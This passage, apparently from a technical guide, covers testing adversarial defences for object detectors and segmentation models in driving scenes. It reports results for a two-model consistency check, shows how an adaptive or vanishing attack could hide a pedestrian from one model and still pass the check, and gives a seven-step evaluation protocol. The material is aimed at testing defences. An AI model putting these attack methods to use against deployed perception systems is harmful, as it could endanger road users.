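The check flags the image if $C$ falls below a threshold. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six of these match, $C$ is (2 × 6)/(10 + 8), or 0.67.

The test used 30 pairs of models and 1,000 driving images, with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255 against one model of each pair. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs and backbones. The perturbation transferred from one model to the other but produced different false objects in each, so their outputs disagreed even more.

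Chen and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the check. The attack damages both models while making their candidate boxes more alike before NMS, and a weight $\beta$ balances the two aims. The table gives results for one pair of models.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
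| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with consistency | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even with $\beta = 0.995$, the area under the curve was 0.95. The mAP figures in the table match a RetinaNet paired with a Mask R-CNN, which is not one of the best pairs, so the 0.95 does not show a drop from 0.999.

The adaptive attack is still a limited test because it tries to ruin the whole output, and two models rarely output the same false objects. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker hides one of them, a pedestrian, from the detector alone. Nine pairs still agree, so $C$ is 18/19, or 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. Hiding the pedestrian from both models would leave $C$ at 1. Removing every object from both would make $C$ 0/0, so the system needs a separate rule for empty scenes.

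A vanishing attack could therefore pass the check without any consistency loss, if it does not affect the other objects. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Halmosi and colleagues argue more generally that one perturbation can mislead several tasks or models at once, so such checks are useful in practice but not hard defences.

False alarms matter too. At 10 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises an alarm about every 10 seconds.

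### Steps of an adequate test

1. **Write down the claim.** State the attacker's goal, the budget and its norm, what the attacker knows, and the score that should stay high. "Pedestrians stay detected at 8/255 when the attacker has the weights" is testable, whereas "robust to adversarial attacks" is not.
2. **Compute new perturbations on the finished model.** Use the defended weights and include every added component in the gradient. If a component is random, average the gradient over several runs. If it blocks the gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation during the attack. Croce and colleagues note that denoising defences for segmentation have faced only limited attacks, and that stronger tests broke similar defences for classifiers.
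3. **Use attacks that the developer did not train on.** For segmentation, start with SEA and add an attack of a different type. For detection, attack the class and box losses separately, then run vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. Keep the worst result for each image where the score allows it.
4. **Check the attack itself.** Vary the steps and the budget, and try perturbations from other models, including the undefended version.
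5. **Design an attack against the defence itself.** For a consistency check, hide one object from one model, then from both. For a discriminator, make attacked images look clean.
6. **Train a control.** Fine-tune the original model on clean images for the same number of epochs and attack it in the same way. Any robustness it shows did not come from the defence.
7. **Report what the defence costs.** Give the clean score, the running time and the results for small objects. For a certified model, add the norm, the radius and the share of outputs without a certificate.
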